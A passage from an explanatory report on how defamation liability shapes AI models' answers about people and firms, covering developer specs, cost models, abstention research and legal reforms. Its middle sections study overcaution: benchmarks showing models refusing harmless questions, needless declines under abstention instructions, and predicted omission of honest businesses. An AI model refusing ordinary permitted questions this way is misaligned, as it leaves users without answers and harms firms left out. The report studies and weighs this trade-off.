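Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, and they openly include legal risk among their reasons. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three company aims, which are to help users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". It gives sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake the model should avoid.

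OpenAI's specific rules treat people and businesses differently. A model must decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and customers who build on OpenAI's models cannot switch this rule off. For public figures, the model can give information generally public and unlikely to cause harm. The model should cite sources for personal data where possible. But when a user asks for a list of estate agents in a Texas town, OpenAI treats a refusal on privacy grounds as a mistake.

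Under these rules, an assistant could discuss Calder Roofing's licence and court record but might refuse to say whether Daniel Marsh, a private individual, has a criminal conviction. Refusing would protect Marsh from being confused with an embezzler of the same name. It would also deny an accurate answer to someone with good reason to ask, though she could still search the court records.

OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention clearer guidance on questions with false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises matters for a question such as "Why is Calder Roofing a scam?", which takes the accusation for granted.

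In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks its Claude models to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to the company. It adds that needless refusals have real downsides. Both companies therefore acknowledge both sides of the trade-off, but published rules cannot show how a model balances them in practice. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the rules it had published.

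### Whether liability buys accuracy

The case for liability is that companies will try to reduce the chance of error, p, before they give up the gain from a warning, g. Suppose the assistant has evidence against Calder Exteriors with a 5% chance of error. Without a check, the warning loses the developer nine cents on average, because the gain is one cent and the expected cost of a suit is ten. Now suppose looking up the firm's registration number and the court docket costs half a cent and cuts the chance of error to 0.2%. The expected cost of a suit falls to 0.4 cents, so the developer gains 0.1 cents on average after paying for the check, and it gives the warning. Without the threat of a suit, it would have skipped the check to save the half cent.

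The result depends on how much the check reduces the chance of error and how much it costs. If the check cut that chance only to 1%, or cost a full cent, the developer would choose silence.

Two lawyers at White & Case expect companies to invest in precautions. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), they advise developers to test models before release with questions about people and organisations, correct false answers quickly after a complaint, and have people review answers on sensitive subjects such as crime. They also recommend keeping logs of prompts and outputs as proof of good faith. Keeping logs is less obviously in a company's interest, since a claimant could use them to show how many people read the libel.

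The later AI Overview, which warned users not to confuse the Munich publisher with the dubious firm, supports this view because it is better for everyone involved than silence. But Google attributed the change to a machine-learning update, so the complaint may have had nothing to do with it.

Developers need models that can recognise when they lack the evidence for an accusation, while remaining useful. Small experiments suggest that training can achieve much of this. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model with three billion parameters that its developers rewarded for declining unanswerable questions and correctly explaining what was missing. It improved at both and still performed well on answerable questions. Making models larger does not seem to produce this skill automatically. An explanation of what is missing would also help the homeowner see what to check, unlike a general notice about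 errors.

Simple instructions also work, but they can make models decline too often. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined an instruction to abstain with a separate mechanism for blocking unsupported answers. Across three older OpenAI models, the rate at which they answered when they should have declined fell to between 0% and 4%. Two of the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The main test had only fifty questions, so the 10% figure is rough.

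Other research gives reason for caution. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when AI agents should decline to act, reviews earlier work on models that refuse too much or too little. In OR-Bench, a test with 80,000 prompts, models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. An earlier test, XSTest, showed that alarming words alone could make a model refuse an innocent question. A homeowner asking about a scam or a conviction would use such words. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining. One method of adjusting a model's internal activity reduced needless refusals by 33%.

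Whether 10% is too many needless refusals depends on what the refusals prevent. If, for illustration, a true warning is worth $500 and a false accusation costs $2,000, a developer should accept losing up to four true warnings to avoid one false accusation. None of these tests included questions about whether a named firm was honest, so nobody yet knows whether a cautious assistant would lose more than four true warnings for each false accusation it avoided.

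Caution can also hurt honest firms. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) predicts that answer engines will respond to the Munich ruling by no longer naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. Calder Roofing would be an obvious candidate for omission because it is easily confused with Calder Exteriors. It would lose customers who never hear of it, and defamation law offers no remedy for being left out.

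Researchers could test whether liability makes AI Overviews more accurate or mostly makes them withhold warnings. They could take firms that regulators have sued and firms with clean records, ask about each in German and in French, and compare how often AI Overviews warned about them before and after the Munich judgment of May 2026. Greater accuracy should reduce false accusations but leave true warnings in place, whereas withholding warnings should reduce both.

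### Who gets the protection

The chance of a successful suit differs greatly from one person to another. Starbuck has sued two of the largest technology companies and follows closely what their assistants write about him. If a false accusation against somebody like him has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a successful suit, and the other figures are unchanged, the developer should accuse him only when the chance of error is below 1 in 200,000. If the chance of a successful suit is 1 in 10 million, as it might be for a roofer who will probably never see the answer, the developer can tolerate a chance of error of almost one half.

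This reverses *Gertz*, which protected private people more than public figures. The actual malice rule does lower s for public figures, but Blackburn never had to prove actual malice. Even a failed suit brings the defendant legal fees and bad publicity, which the formula leaves out.

Pressure from powerful people can improve an assistant for everyone, for instance if it leads the developer to stop the assistant from inventing accusations about anyone. It does little for others if the developer only blocks one name. Pressure may also make answers less accurate. A developer that politicians accuse of bias against conservatives could start judging conservatives too leniently, just as rating agencies may have lowered their grades after critics called them too generous. Asking the same question about comparable people in both parties, as Castro did, is a simple way to detect this, and researchers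 could repeat it after every settlement of this kind.

### Proposed remedies

The proposals below change different parts of the calculation.

| Proposal | What changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower damages after a prompt correction | C falls | More warnings, including some false ones |
| Published error rates | g rises for accurate assistants | Depends on which errors count |
| Compulsory insurance | A premium replaces C | More warnings, with less care if premiums ignore claims |
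| Full immunity | s falls to zero | More accusations and less checking |
| Protection for accurate reports of official records | s falls for documented claims only | More true warnings |
| Liability for careless praise | Praise gains a cost | Less praise and more silence |

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. One American model is the Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act of 1993, which only a few states have adopted in some form. Under the uniform text, a publisher that corrects a falsehood within 45 days of a request generally owes only the economic loss that the claimant can prove. If a similar rule cut the cost of a suit from $200,000 to $20,000, the developer would tolerate a 5% chance of error instead of 0.5%.

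Unlike a newspaper, an AI company often knows which accounts received the false answer, so the law could require it to send each of them a correction to qualify for such a safe harbour. The safe harbour should not protect companies that merely block whatever anybody complains about. Otherwise it would share the main weakness of notice-and-blocking and reward companies for hiding the lawsuit against Calder Exteriors.

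Published error rates would let customers compare assistants, as default rates let investors compare rating agencies. An assistant that never says anything bad about anyone would rank first on false accusations alone, so developers would also have to publish the share of known frauds their assistants missed. They may resist, because a claimant could use either rate in court.

With compulsory insurance, someone like Calder could recover damages even from a small app that has no money. The app's owner would still have a financial reason to check the assistant's accusations if the premium rises with each claim, but not if the insurer charges every app the same. An insurer might also insist that the assistant refuse to discuss named firms. A legislature would first have to find insurers willing to sell the cover, at a time when many are filing exclusions.

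Protecting accurate reports of official records favours true warnings most directly. Many states protect fair reports of court proceedings, and legislatures could confirm that this protection covers an assistant that links to the record and states the outcome correctly. The assistant could then safely report the attorney general's suit against Calder Exteriors. The rule would not protect it if it attributed the suit to Calder Roofing, or presented an accusation against Sergii Grybniak as a court's finding. Nor would the rule help with frauds that no authority has noticed yet.

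Making developers liable for careless praise would discourage it, but would not give them a reason to warn users. In the example of the probably crooked firm, an expected liability cost of five cents would make praise unprofitable, but the developer would then stay silent, because a warning would still lose it 19 cents.

A 2023 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which lapsed, would have removed any Section 230 protection from claims over generative AI. That would have raised s, mainly by settling whether AI companies have this protection, a question they have so far avoided raising in the defamation cases. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for defective design or failure to warn. It would also raise s, at least for claimants who can identify a safer design.

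Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would offer developers a safe harbour if they publish technical documentation about their models. But it would cover only errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, so it would not cover the homeowner's question. Neither 2025 bill appears to have passed by early December 2026, and any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

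In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper in July 2025 on gaps in liability for harm from AI. The Defamation Act 2013 contains a complaints procedure that can protect website operators, but only for statements that somebody else posted. A British safe harbour for an assistant's own sentences would therefore probably need a new statute.
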